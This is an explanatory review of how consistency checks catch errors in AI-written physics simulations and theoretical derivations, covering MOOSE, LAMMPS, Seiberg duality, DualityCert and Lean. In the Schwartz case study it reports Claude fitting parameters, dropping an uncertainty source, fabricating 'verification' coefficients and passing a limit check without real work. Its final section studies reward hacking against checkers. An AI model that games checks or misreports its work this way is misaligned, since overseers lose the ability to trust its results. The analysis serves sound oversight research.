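Under its published rules, Song and colleagues' verifier would report the absorbing wall, the missing source and the steady state as violations. It would also report the diffusivity and the starting distribution if both the request and the file gave plain numbers. If they gave different formulas, it would return "unresolved" rather than accept the file, because it doesn't check whether two formulas are equivalent.

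Wrong coefficients were the most common error in the models' files. A balance calculated with the request's figures would reveal some of them. For example, it would reveal a wrong heat capacity, which changes how much heat a block of metal stores at a given temperature. It usually wouldn't reveal a wrong diffusivity or conductivity.

Looking at the result is unlikely to help much either. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes a system in which a model examines eight frames of an animation and judges whether, for example, heat spreads as expected. This can catch a wave that travels backwards. But it would probably miss code that wrongly treats a varied material as uniform, because the heat would still spread in a way that looks natural.

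The verifier doesn't test whether the grid is fine enough or whether the solver reached an accurate answer, so it can't replace checks on the output. It also works only where a program can read the equation from the code. Song and colleagues expect the same approach to work for FEniCS, FreeFEM and several other simulation tools, but not directly for OpenFOAM, a popular fluid-dynamics package that doesn't expose its equations in the same form.

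### Checking code against a misread request

The verifier described so far relies on an expert's reference for comparison. But someone who asks a model for a new simulation usually has only a plain-language description, which must be turned into a precise specification.

Song and colleagues had each of seven models read the request, write its own specification and then write an input file. The model then got one chance to improve the file, with one of three kinds of feedback: an instruction to check its own file, the log from running it, or a report from the verifier listing where the file didn't match the model's specification. The researchers scored the files against the expert reference by the weighted share of checks satisfied, so a perfect file gets 1.

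The verifier's report did better than self-checking for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, by 0.024 each. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, it did significantly worse than self-checking and left their files worse than they were at the start. The difference was not significant for the other two models.

Suppose a chemical should decay according to the request. The model's specification wrongly has it growing, but the model then writes correct code. The verifier flags the decay as a violation, and the model changes it to growth. Song and colleagues found this pattern, in which the model removes a reported violation and thereby introduces a real one, in 28 of the 35 cases where the report lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score and 30 of the 54 where it lowered GPT-5.4's. Self-checking with the same faulty specification produced the pattern only twice, both times in the same model, though the paper's counts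 of "0 and 2" leave unclear which one.

Running the code would not have shown the damage. For GPT-5.4, more files ran after the verifier's report (143) than after self-checking (138), although the files in the verifier group were less faithful to the request.

To confirm that the specifications were to blame, the researchers corrected them in stages and repeated the experiment. The table gives the score after the verifier's report minus the score after self-checking.

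| Specification errors corrected | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.037 | −0.018 | −0.048 |
| One third | 0.000 | +0.025 | −0.021 |
| Two thirds | +0.026 | +0.041 | −0.001 |
| All that could be matched | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.012 |

The report's advantage grew at every stage. Both kinds of feedback used the same corrected specification, so the models evidently made better use of it when a program did the comparison. GPT-5.4 mini gained after a third of the corrections to the specification, while GPT-6 Luna needed nearly all of them.

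A specification that is accurate on average can still do harm, because one wrong line is enough if the verifier turns it into an instruction. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models and was still among those the report harmed most.

Unit checks have a similar problem when a model assigns the dimensions, but here the model also rewrites correct code to match the mistake. The remedy would be for a person to approve the specification before it is used to check code. This looks feasible because a list of terms, coefficients and boundary conditions is much shorter than the code and doesn't require knowledge of MOOSE, but Song and colleagues didn't test how well people do it. The sign errors in their reference files suggest that experts will miss some mistakes.

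### Broken laws in real scientific software

MOOSE input files are unusually easy to read. Most scientific code is ordinary programming spread over many files, and its developers rely on tests that compare the results of small examples with expected ones. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 244 tasks from six established scientific packages, mostly repairs that the packages' maintainers had already made. The best model at the time, Claude 4.5 Opus, completed 44%. Models have improved a lot since, but its case studies show which errors an invariant check could have found.

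In one task, the quantum chemistry package PySCF miscounted electrons. The calculation puts up to two electrons in each orbital, so the program distributes half the electrons and doubles the result. For a molecule with 15 electrons, half is 7.5. The agent's repair rounded this to 8, and doubling gave 16. The calculation still converges, and tests on molecules with an even number of electrons still pass. A check that adds up the electrons and compares the total with the input would catch the error.

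Another task concerned OpenMM, a program for molecular simulation. To calculate electrical forces efficiently, OpenMM splits them into two parts, and a parameter called α determines where the split falls. The energy shouldn't depend on α. But for a system with a net charge, changing α from 3 to 4 shifted the energy by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole, because two of the program's force models lacked a correction. After the agent added it, the difference fell to about 0.001, then to 0.00002 with a finer grid and tighter tolerances. The bug report had already named the missing correction, so the agent used the comparison only to reproduce the fault and confirm the repair. However, the existing tests had never compared energies at different values of α for charged systems with those force models.

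A third agent had to write the starting conditions for a simulated wormhole. The geometry depends on a quantity ψ, which is 1 plus the contributions of a row of masses on either side of the middle. The agent left out the 1 and omitted an absolute value, which made half of the masses negative. The resulting ψ still satisfies the equation that general relativity imposes here, ∇²ψ = 0, because each contribution satisfies it separately, whatever its sign. A check on the equation's residual would pass. Checking the limiting case far from the wormhole would expose the error, because space should be flat there and ψ should approach 1, but the agent's version approaches 0.

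The documentation supplied with this task also omits the absolute value from the formula, so the agent was following a faulty specification. A program that compared the agent's code with the documentation would not have caught the negative masses.

A failed check doesn't always lead to the right repair. In a PySCF calculation for diamond, one part of the energy that must be negative came out positive. The agent attributed this to the order of the orbitals and sorted them, but the cause was a single wrong sign in another file, in the code that relates equivalent positions in the crystal.

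The packages' own tests also passed a faulty repair and failed one that gave the correct energy. RDKit, a chemistry package, is supposed to reject molecules with impossible geometry when it builds three-dimensional models. It was also rejecting some possible ones, so an agent lowered the threshold for all molecules from 0.50 to 0.20. The tests passed because they contained no impossible molecules, but Duston and colleagues found that the new version would build those too. An agent's repair to a PySCF calculation would have passed a test of the physics alone, since it reached the correct energy to nine decimal places. It failed because the package's test allowed nine rounds of calculation and the repair needed about 16.

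### Writing the tests before the code

If ordinary tests are unreliable, experts could write down the physical conditions first and make the model keep working until its code satisfies them. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, tried this on a problem in combustion: how long does a hot mixture containing hydrogen take to ignite? Their examples of suitable tests include:

- The mass fractions of all the chemicals add up to 1.
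- Pressure, density and temperature satisfy the ideal gas law.
- No mass fraction is negative or above 1, and the temperature stays within set limits.
- The amount of nitrogen, which doesn't react, stays the same.
- Energies and reaction rates have the right units.

Several AI agents then shared the work. One planned, one wrote candidate programs, one ran them and fixed crashes, and one applied the tests and sent back the failures. Four of five attempts produced a working program, usually after five or six rounds, and the other ran out of budget. The published program agreed with an expert's to within 0.0031% on average. Five commercial systems from 2025, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, failed on the same problem.

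This is encouraging, but it is only one problem. Sharma and Raman also tried the underlying open models without the tests, but also without the ability to run their code or look anything up, so some of the gain may have come from repeated attempts.

Tolerances also need to allow for rounding error. Sharma and Raman give 10⁻¹⁶ as the tolerance for checking that the mass fractions sum to 1. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, the closest number to 1 that a computer can represent differs from it by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the sum has to equal 1 exactly to pass. Taken literally, the test would flag many correct programs for ordinary rounding.

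The listed tests would also miss one of the main errors that Sharma and Raman found. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used equations for a gas at constant pressure, while the researchers wanted a gas in a rigid container, at constant volume. A correct constant-pressure simulation passes all five tests, because its mass fractions add up to 1, it obeys the gas law and nitrogen is conserved. A sixth test, that the density stays constant, would rule it out. The prompt had not mentioned constant volume, so the models had to guess, as with some of the specifications in MooseBench.

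One open model defined ignition as the moment when the temperature has risen by 100 degrees, which Sharma and Raman judged wrong. No conservation law can settle whether that definition is right, because the answer depends on what the user means by ignition.

Sharma and Raman argue that if specialists write the tests, any failure in the generated code points to a gap in the tests. Treating failures this way is useful in practice because each new one suggests another condition to add. But holding specialists responsible for every failure is demanding, since they would have to foresee every plausible misreading of the problem.

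### What molecular simulation scripts still lack

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, measured how much automatic checks can catch without any tests of the physics. They asked eight language models to write scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular simulation program, and collected ten scripts per model for each of three tasks. A program checked the grammar of every script and ran it for ten steps. The scripts that ran were then checked against a list of physical requirements, such as system size, temperature and run length.

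| Task | Correct grammar | Ran | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold aluminium at room temperature | 76 of 80 | 67 | 58 |
| Heat nickel until it melts | 69 of 80 | 57 | 23 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a target | 48 of 80 | 13 | 1 |

The "ran" column includes scripts that ran only after the researchers replaced the description of the forces between atoms with a placeholder. Experts checked the physics by hand for the five older models, but Holbrook and colleagues used an automatic version of the checklist for the three newest, so those counts are less certain.

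They then gave two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the grammar check and the ten-step run as a tool to use while writing the scripts. Five of six scripts were fully correct, including one for the projectile. Most passed on the first try, so there was little for the tool to fix.

The sixth script, Sonnet's version of the projectile task, passed every automatic stage, but an expert reviewer found that it multiplied the system's dimensions by the niobium lattice spacing one extra time. This made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction and gave it about 36 times the intended volume.

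Holbrook and colleagues call the lack of automatic checks on scientific correctness the most pressing limitation of their method. They propose monitoring whether energy and momentum stay constant during the simulation, whether temperature and pressure settle at their targets, and whether the density changes as it should when a metal melts. Such checks could run on short simulations with little compute and wouldn't have to be rewritten for each task.

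The checks would catch some wrong inputs indirectly. Several scripts gave the projectile's speed as 2,000, the value in metres per second, but LAMMPS was using ångströms per picosecond, so the number should have been 20. At a hundred times the intended speed, an atom would travel about 2 ångströms in a typical time step, most of the distance to its nearest neighbour, and the simulation would probably stop conserving energy.

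The oversized system is harder to catch this way, since a large piece of niobium conserves energy and momentum as well as a small one. A unit check like the one that found mismatched metres and centimetres in drone software could flag the extra multiplication if it distinguished ångströms from lattice spacings. A program that counted the atoms and compared the number with the requested size could also catch the error, provided it had read the request correctly.

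## How far do consistency checks go in theoretical physics?

Consistency checks can exclude many wrong theories in seconds, and physicists have accepted some famous results mainly because those results kept passing them. In the most mathematical parts of physics, there is often little other evidence. A programmer can compare a doubtful simulation with a trusted one or with a measurement, but a theorist who proposes that two sets of equations describe the same physics may have neither a measurement nor a proof.

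Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, explains that proving an exact result about a theory like that of the strong nuclear force would first require constructing the theory rigorously, which is a sizable part of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Physicists trust such results without proof because the arguments for them fit together and independent routes lead to the same quantity. Yu (2026), in *DUALITY CERT*, adds that experimental data are usually unavailable too, so consistency checks are the main way to judge a proposal.

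### An anomaly check worked by hand

In 1994 Nathan Seiberg argued in *Electric-Magnetic Duality in Supersymmetric Non-Abelian Gauge Theories* that two different theories have the same physics at low energies. Both resemble the theory of the strong nuclear force, in which particles called gluons carry the force between quarks. Quarks come in several types, called flavours, and each carries one of three kinds of charge, called colours. Seiberg's theories are also supersymmetric, so every particle has a partner. The gluons' partners, called gluinos, are fermions, as are quarks and electrons.

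The first theory, called the electric theory, has N_c colours and N_f flavours. The second, the magnetic theory, has N_f − N_c colours, the same number of flavours and N_f² extra colourless particles called mesons. A meson is normally a quark bound to an antiquark, but these mesons are elementary. If the electric theory has 3 colours and 7 flavours, the magnetic theory has 4 colours, 7 flavours and 49 mesons.

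Comparing the two theories directly is difficult because the force is strong in one where it is weak in the other, and ordinary calculations fail when the force is strong. *Matching Conditions and Duality in N=1 SUSY Gauge Theories* points out that physicists can still reliably calculate anomalies in both theories. An anomaly measures how badly quantum effects would break a symmetry if a force acted on the charge associated with that symmetry. Gerard 't Hooft argued that an anomaly is the same at every energy scale. If two theories become identical at low energies, their anomalies must therefore match, and physicists can calculate those anomalies from each theory's list of particles at high energies.

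The simplest anomaly here is the trace of the R-charge, the sum of the R-charges of all the fermions. The R-charge belongs to a symmetry that acts differently on a particle and its partner. Each gluino has an R-charge of 1. A quark and its partner share one listed R-charge, which is 4/7 in the electric theory. The quark's own R-charge is always one less than the listed value, so here it is −3/7. The same rule applies to the mesons.

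| Fermions | Number | R-charge of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric gluinos | 3² − 1 = 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Electric quarks and antiquarks | 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 | −3/7 | −18 |
| **Electric theory** | | | **−10** |
| Magnetic gluinos | 4² − 1 = 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Magnetic quarks and antiquarks | 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 | −4/7 | −32 |
| Fermions that belong to the mesons | 7² = 49 | 1/7 | 7 |
| **Magnetic theory** | | | **−10** |

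The traces match, and so does a second anomaly, the sum of the cubes of the same charges, which is 230/49 in both theories. If a language model proposed the magnetic theory but forgot the mesons, the trace for that theory would be −17 and the check would flag the error.

### Wrong theories with the right trace

A wrong theory can match both sums. Suppose a model proposes a magnetic theory with 10 colours instead of 4, and sets the R-charges by the usual rules. The gluinos contribute 99, the quarks 140 × (−10/7) = −200 and the mesons 49 × 13/7 = 91, so the trace is again −10. The sum of the cubes is again 230/49. Both electric sums depend only on even powers of the number of colours, so they are the same for 3 and −3, but replacing 3 with −3 changes the number of magnetic colours from 7 − 3 = 4 to 7 − (−3) = 10.

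A different anomaly excludes the theory with 10 magnetic colours. It belongs to a symmetry that mixes the flavours of the quarks but does not act on the antiquarks. *A Crash Course in Supersymmetric Field Theory Across Dimensions* (2026) calculates this anomaly on both sides of the duality. In the electric theory it equals the number of colours, 3. In the magnetic theory the quarks contribute −4 and the mesons 7, which also gives 3. With 10 magnetic colours the total would be −10 + 7 = −3, which does not match the electric theory.

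An anomaly sum of this kind cannot detect a missing interaction. The magnetic theory has an interaction term that couples each meson to a magnetic quark and antiquark. Physicists write such terms in a formula called the superpotential, and each term must have a total R-charge of 2. This term meets the rule, since the listed charges are 8/7 for the meson and 3/7 each for the quark and antiquark. If someone deletes the term but keeps the charges fixed, the table of particles doesn't change and the trace is still −10. The charge-2 rule doesn't reveal the deletion either, because it applies only to terms that are in the superpotential.

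Comparing the symmetries of the two theories does catch the deletion. *Dualities in all order finite N=1 gauge theories* notes that without the interaction, the magnetic theory would have an extra symmetry, acting only on the mesons, that the electric theory lacks. Listing the colourless combinations of particles in each theory also catches it. The interaction removes the combinations of one magnetic quark and one magnetic antiquark from the magnetic theory's list. Without it, 49 of them remain, each with R-charge 6/7, whereas the electric theory's quark-antiquark pairs all have R-charge 8/7.

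### A certificate for duality claims

Yu turned checks like these into a program, DualityCert. Its input is a pair of theories with their particles, R-charges and interactions. The theories are networks of several strong-like forces, which string theorists use to describe certain geometries. The program computes with exact fractions, so the anomaly checks need no tolerance. It has four families of checks:

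| Family | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Anomalies | Quantum effects must not make either theory inconsistent, and the anomalies of shared symmetries must match |
| Superpotential | Each interaction term has a total R-charge of 2 and no net colour |
| Central charge | A number that roughly measures how much can vary in a theory is the same in both |
| Chiral ring | The two theories have the same colourless combinations of certain fields, up to a size limit |

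DualityCert runs fewer independent tests than it seems to. It calculates the central charge as 3/32 × (3 × the sum of the cubed charges − the trace of the charges). If both of these anomaly sums match, the central charges must match too, so the third family of checks can't catch an error in the charges that the first one misses.

A claim gets a certificate if at least one check passes and none fails. The certificate means that the program found no inconsistency in what it tested, not that the duality is true. In a typical certificate, 11 of the 23 listed checks have a verdict, and the other 12 are marked unknown, not applicable or not implemented. One of those 12, which runs only on request, compares the two theories' superconformal indices, long series that count protected states. The program also takes the R-charges as given instead of calculating the ones the theory would have at low energies.

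A failed check isn't always conclusive either. For theories without colourless elementary particles, the chiral-ring check counts combinations by the number of fields in them. A duality can turn one field into a combination of two, so a true duality need not preserve this count. The program also applies a balance rule that physics doesn't impose on forces with two colours, and omits the anomaly that does constrain them. Yu acknowledges these limits, which mean that not every check in DualityCert tests a physical invariant.

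### Repairing 145 broken claims

Yu then tested whether language models could use the verifier to repair broken claims. Each of the 145 claims started as a certified pair, and a program made one change to the magnetic theory. It deleted an interaction in 38 cases, flipped the sign of one in 13, shifted the R-charges in 52 and changed the number of colours of one force in 42. The model had to return a complete corrected theory.

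Two rules made it harder to pass without a real repair. First, a model could not submit an exact copy of the electric theory, which would pass because any theory matches itself. As Yu describes the rule, it would not stop a copy with one field renamed. Second, in 111 of the 145 cases, the final test compared combinations of up to five fields, while the test the model worked with during the repair compared combinations of up to three. In the other 34 cases the two tests were the same.

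Yu preregistered the experiment, fixing the analysis plan before the first model call that counted toward the results. The main study used two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus, and a separately registered extension used MiniMax-M2.5. The table shows the share of claims that received a certificate over three runs.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
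| Up to five attempts, told only that the last one failed | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| The same, with failed checks listed under neutral labels | 14.7% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| The same, with failed checks listed by name | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Up to eleven independent attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |

DeepSeek-Chat gained 8.3 percentage points and Qwen-Plus gained 7.1 from retrying after being told only "failed". Some gain is expected, since the models had five attempts instead of one. Naming the failed checks added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but made no detectable difference for the other two models. For Qwen-Plus, naming the checks also did 6.4 points better than giving a list of the same length with neutral labels, so the names themselves were useful.

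DeepSeek-Chat and MiniMax-M2.5 did much better than with feedback when they started afresh each time and the verifier kept the first answer that passed. This comparison is slightly unfair to feedback, because a malformed answer ended a feedback run but not a series of fresh attempts, and about a third or more of the feedback runs ended that way. Yu also compared fresh attempts with a sequence of eleven attempts that began with a single attempt, followed by bare retries and then named feedback. Fresh attempts scored 10.3 points higher for DeepSeek-Chat but 14.7 points lower for Qwen-Plus. When each claim contained two errors, DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most 7% of the claims with any method tried.

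These figures don't show whether the repaired pairs were true duals, because success meant earning a certificate and no physicist judged the pairs. The study also can't show how many errors DualityCert misses, because Yu kept a broken claim only if the program flagged it. Yu discarded another 52 candidates for which the program didn't give the expected verdict. Some of these may have been errors the program missed, and others changes with no physical effect.

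### Schwartz and the plots that were too good

DualityCert works because Seiberg duality comes with a standard list of checks. Most research calculations have no such list, so somebody has to think of the right checks. Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who supervised Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, had to do this for a calculation of the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. Near C = 3/4, the usual approximation predicts an unphysical spike. Resummation removes the spike by adding up the largest terms from every order of the approximation instead of stopping after the first few orders.

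Claude divided the project into 102 tasks, compiled an old simulation program and derived formulas. It soon had plots in which theory and simulation agreed, though it had adjusted parameters to make them match. Later Schwartz asked for a band around the predicted curve to show the uncertainty from three standard sources. Claude dropped one source because it decided that source made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve, which produced a plot that looked the way a physicist would hope.

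Asking Claude to verify its own work didn't solve the problem. Schwartz wanted to know whether the resummed formulas agreed with the ordinary calculation when expanded term by term. Claude wrote several "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It had chosen some of them to make the consistency condition hold, so the condition tested nothing. Claude conceded that this was not a verification only after Schwartz objected. In another part of the draft, it had asserted how low-energy radiation changes C without deriving it, and a fresh derivation gave a different dependence.

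Claude had carried over the central formula, the factorization formula, from another physical system. This formula splits the prediction into separate parts for the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation, and the wrong version looked natural. Once Schwartz had located the problem, a short instruction to derive the jet part from first principles was enough to correct it.

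### Changing the scale and switching off the resummation

Schwartz then asked for the field's standard cross-checks, and each one revealed bugs. One of them tests renormalization group invariance by changing the arbitrary energy scale, μ. The strength of the force, g, depends on μ, so other terms must offset the change to keep the prediction the same.

A simplified example shows how the check works. Suppose a quantity measured at energy Q is

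P = g + g² ln(μ/Q),

and g falls from 0.1 at μ = Q to 0.0935 at μ = 2Q. The formula leaves out terms of order g³ and higher, so a small change in P is acceptable, say up to 2%.

| Formula | P at μ = Q | P at μ = 2Q | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g + g² ln(μ/Q), correct | 0.1000 | 0.0996 | −0.4% | Pass |
| g, with the logarithm left out | 0.1000 | 0.0935 | −6.5% | Flag |
| g − g² ln(μ/Q), wrong sign | 0.1000 | 0.0875 | −12.5% | Flag |
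| g + g² ln(μ/Q) + g², with a false extra term | 0.1100 | 0.1083 | −1.5% | Pass |

The last formula is 10% too high and still passes. The check is good at finding errors in the terms that depend on μ, but a wrong constant looks much like the terms the approximation leaves out.

The other check that Schwartz mentions, the fixed-order limit, can catch some wrong constants. A resummed formula must reproduce the ordinary calculation when expanded in powers of the force's strength. If the ordinary calculation gives 1 − aL², where a is the strength and L is a large logarithm, then the resummed formula exp(−aL²) passes because it expands to 1 − aL² + a²L⁴/2 and so on. The formula exp(−2aL²) fails because its expansion starts with 1 − 2aL². But a formula with an extra a²L³ term would still pass, because the comparison stops at the first power of a.

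Claude also passed a limit check without doing the physics. It had simplified the code to multiply an existing formula by one factor that was supposed to contain the whole resummation. When that factor is 1, the code returns the existing formula, as it should. Any factor would pass this test, so passing it was no evidence that the resummation was right. After hours of debugging, Claude acknowledged that it had cheated.

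### How much weight can one case bear?

The final paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken three to five months without AI. The case is good evidence that standard cross-checks find errors in a polished draft that a language model presents as finished, but it gives no figure for incremental recall, the additional share of errors that these checks catch.

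A cross-check also may or may not have exposed the wrong factorization formula. If Claude had copied every part from the other system, the parts might still have compensated for a change of scale, as they did in that system. A comparison with the ordinary calculation for the C-parameter was more likely to expose the error. GPT, Gemini and Claude shared several errors, including a stray log(4π) that remained because they all mishandled a standard subtraction.

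The best agents now make far fewer mistakes on calculations of this size, but some agents still copy formulas from the wrong setting. When Chandra and colleagues tested newer agents on a problem about black holes in four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, which they took from a published paper. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem.

A calculation from February 2026 passed stronger checks. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a formula for how likely certain particle collisions are, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Roberts (2026), in a forum discussion, quotes the paper's account of how the physicists tested the formula. They recalculated the result by hand with a known step-by-step method, which comes close to checking against the right answer. They also confirmed that the formula meets several general conditions, including the soft theorem, which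 describes the limit where one particle's energy goes to zero. None of these conditions was obvious from the formula, and nobody had built them in, so passing them is more convincing than Claude's limit.

### Can a proof assistant take over?

Some physicists want to go further and have a proof assistant such as Lean check every step of a derivation. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, call this essential for AI-driven discoveries. Two of them have a stake in it, since Sarra works for a company that develops such tools and Tooby-Smith started Physlib, a shared library of physics in Lean. But the approach has produced results. An attempt to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper about a theory with two kinds of Higgs particle showed that one of its stability conditions missed some edge cases. In quantum information theory, another project checked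 the corrected proof of an important lemma after researchers had found a gap in the original.

Krippendorf and colleagues stress that Lean can't check whether the definitions in a proof describe the intended physics, or whether the assumptions suit the system. Their example defines the kinetic energy of a particle with positive mass m and velocity v as ½mv², and proves that this energy is never negative. The same proof would work if they had defined the energy as mv², twice the correct value.

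To guard against this, they recommend proving that a definition has the expected symmetries, special cases and limits. These are the usual consistency checks applied to definitions, and they have the same weakness. They also warn of theorems that sound like physical laws but only restate a property that the author wrote into a definition.

Douglas accepts that many physical results have no proof to formalize, but argues that an AI system's typical error is to invent an assumption and present it as derived, rather than to get the algebra wrong. As a compromise, Douglas proposes that physicists state every physical assumption as a named item and let Lean prove what follows. Douglas tried this on the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact description of the low-energy behaviour of another supersymmetric theory. In its simplest case, the argument depends on eight physical assumptions and five classical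 mathematical results that Douglas also takes as given. A reviewer can then read this short list instead of the whole derivation.

That list was difficult to write. One assumption said that the theory's corrections form a series, but it constrained the coefficients so little that the first could absorb any difference, so every theory of the general type would have satisfied it. Lean did not flag this, because an assumption that excludes nothing creates no contradiction. Another assumption repeated a textbook statement about a symmetry. When Douglas made the statement precise, it proved false for the simplest theory.

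Numerical checks missed some of these problems. One set of proposed mathematical assumptions passed 62 numerical checks at 40-digit precision. A language model that Douglas had asked to look for faults then found three gaps in the assumptions, including missing conditions at the boundaries. Douglas rejected that version, which was too weak to support the intended theorems.

Yu prefers to start from the checks physicists already use, and argues that a verifier for this kind of physics should not imitate a proof assistant. To Yu's knowledge, no proof assistant contains Seiberg duality. *Towards a formally verified framework for quantum physics*, a 2026 conference talk in favour of formal methods, acknowledges that some people doubt these methods suit physics because they regard it as more intuitive than mathematics.

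DualityCert can reject a bad claim before anyone spends days formalizing it, and Lean can then rule out faulty steps in the derivation of a claim that survives. Krippendorf and colleagues report that language models are now very good at writing Lean proofs but weaker at choosing definitions, so a person still has to judge the definitions. If a reviewer approves a wrong definition, the proof will be correct but about the wrong physics. Neither Krippendorf and colleagues nor Douglas measured how often physicists would notice a wrong definition.

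## What happens when a model is rewarded or told to pass the checks?

Checks catch fewer errors when a model is rewarded or told to pass them. Every check lets some wrong answers through, and a process that keeps whatever passes will accumulate them. In the MatPCR experiment, after two rounds of feedback, models had moved to values that passed but were seldom right. Training a model to pass can have a stronger effect, because it changes which mistakes the model makes.

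### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a model faces 1,000 problems. It always solves 700 of them, and each attempt at one of the other 300 has a 5% chance of being right. A check flags 80% of wrong answers and no right ones. When the check flags an answer, the model makes a fresh attempt, up to some limit.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Still flagged at the end | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
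|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 715 | 57 | 228 | 7% |
| 5 | 747 | 177 | 76 | 19% |
| 20 | 762 | 237 | 1 | 24% |

Going from one attempt to 20 adds 47 right answers and 180 wrong ones to those that pass the check. The check still flags 80% of the wrong answers it receives. It flags the answers to 228 of the 285 problems that the model gets wrong on a single attempt, but almost none of the final answers to the 238 that are still wrong after 20. An overseer who measured the check's recall on first attempts and then looked only at final answers would wrongly believe that the check was catching most of the errors.

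The hard problems cause this. Each attempt at one has a 5% chance of being right and a 19% chance of being wrong but passing, so about four in five of the answers that eventually pass are wrong. If the model had a 50% chance of being right on each attempt, five in six passing answers would be right. The example also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model repeats the same flagged mistake, fewer of its wrong answers will pass.

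In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A unit check flags wrong units but misses wrong numerical factors, so a model trained on it should make fewer unit mistakes but not necessarily fewer mistakes with factors. The check's recall, the share of mistakes it catches, then falls even on first attempts, before any retries. This isn't always bad, because the model may learn some physics in the process, but the overseer can no longer rely on the old recall figure.

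*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on medical and science questions, with language models as the checkers. A weak checker, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of judgements before training, and a stronger checker agreed on 92%. When the weak checker supplied the reward, it rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger checker, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. The panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the points that the stronger checker newly awarded, though this share didn't grow during training.

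### A reward for writing units

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, tested whether physical checks make a good training reward. Yang trained two versions of a small open model that reads text and images on 2,268 physics problems with known answers. One version received 1 point for a right final answer and nothing otherwise. The other could also gain or lose points for the features in this table, with the total capped at 1.

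| What the program looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| The final answer matches the correct one | +1 |
| The solution puts a final answer in a marked box | +0.10 |
| The solution contains units, and the program recognises all of them | +0.15 |
| The solution contains a fraction that the program can parse | +0.20 |
| The final answer misses an energy or momentum balance by more than 5% | −0.25 |

For the unit term, the program looks for numbers followed by a unit and tries to match each unit to a list of 32. It never compares the two sides of an equation, so it doesn't test whether the units are consistent. Suppose a model calculates the period of a one-metre pendulum as 2π√(g/L), with the fraction upside down, and puts "19.7 s" in the box. A real unit check would flag the formula, but this program would award 0.45 points for the box, the recognised unit and the fraction.

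The balance term is closer to an invariant check, but it tests only the final answer, so it works as a second, looser answer key. Some problems have notes listing what goes into the balance and what comes out. The program uses these to calculate the missing amount and compares the model's answer with it. If 10 joules go in and 4 are accounted for, the answer should be 6. A model that answers 6.2 avoids the penalty but fails the main test, which allows an error of 1%.

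The program deducts points for violating a balance but awards none for satisfying it, which makes sense because a pass proves so little. In practice, a deduction of 0.25 for violations has almost the same effect as a bonus of 0.25 for passes, because the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and training subtracts their average score from each one. The two differ because the total score is capped at 1. With the deduction, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.45 points, while a right one earns 1. With the bonus, a wrong answer could earn 0.70 and a right one would still earn 1, so the gap would shrink from 0.55 to 0.30.

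Yang uses eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons to illustrate the trouble with partial credit. The four correct attempts all reach the cap, including one that gives almost no reasoning. Among the wrong ones, an answer of 42 with units and a fraction earns 0.45, while an answer of 19.8, which narrowly misses the tolerance but has no fraction, earns 0.25. Training would then discourage 42 less than 19.8.

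The simple reward did better on three of four tests with open-ended answers. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Before training | Right answers only | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The partial credit changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of attempts at the same problem, and 87% of these changes were among wrong answers. Yang concludes that the extra points taught the model to produce answers that look right. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Yang trained the partial-credit version only once, and repeated runs of the simple version ranged from 32.2% to 43.4% on PhysReason. The PhysReason result also depends on the judge. With a more lenient language model as judge, the partial-credit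 version scored slightly higher, at 53.5% against 51.9%. Yang's explanation is that this judge wrongly accepted well-formatted near misses, but the same judge also raised the untrained model's score by 25 points. Yang also didn't remove the terms one at a time, so it is unclear whether the unit term did any of the harm.

A designer can also multiply the reward terms instead of adding them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) does this in a reward for writing simulation code. One factor measures accuracy on a hidden test case, and another shrinks as the equation's residual grows. Code that satisfies the equation but gives a useless answer gets almost no reward. The method requires knowing the right answer to the hidden case, so it suits training better than overseeing new research.

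### Running the reasoning with changed inputs

Yang and colleagues, a different group, had more success with partial credit in *Axiomatic World Modeling*, the work that described how models drift into a wrong picture of a problem. Their reward has three parts:

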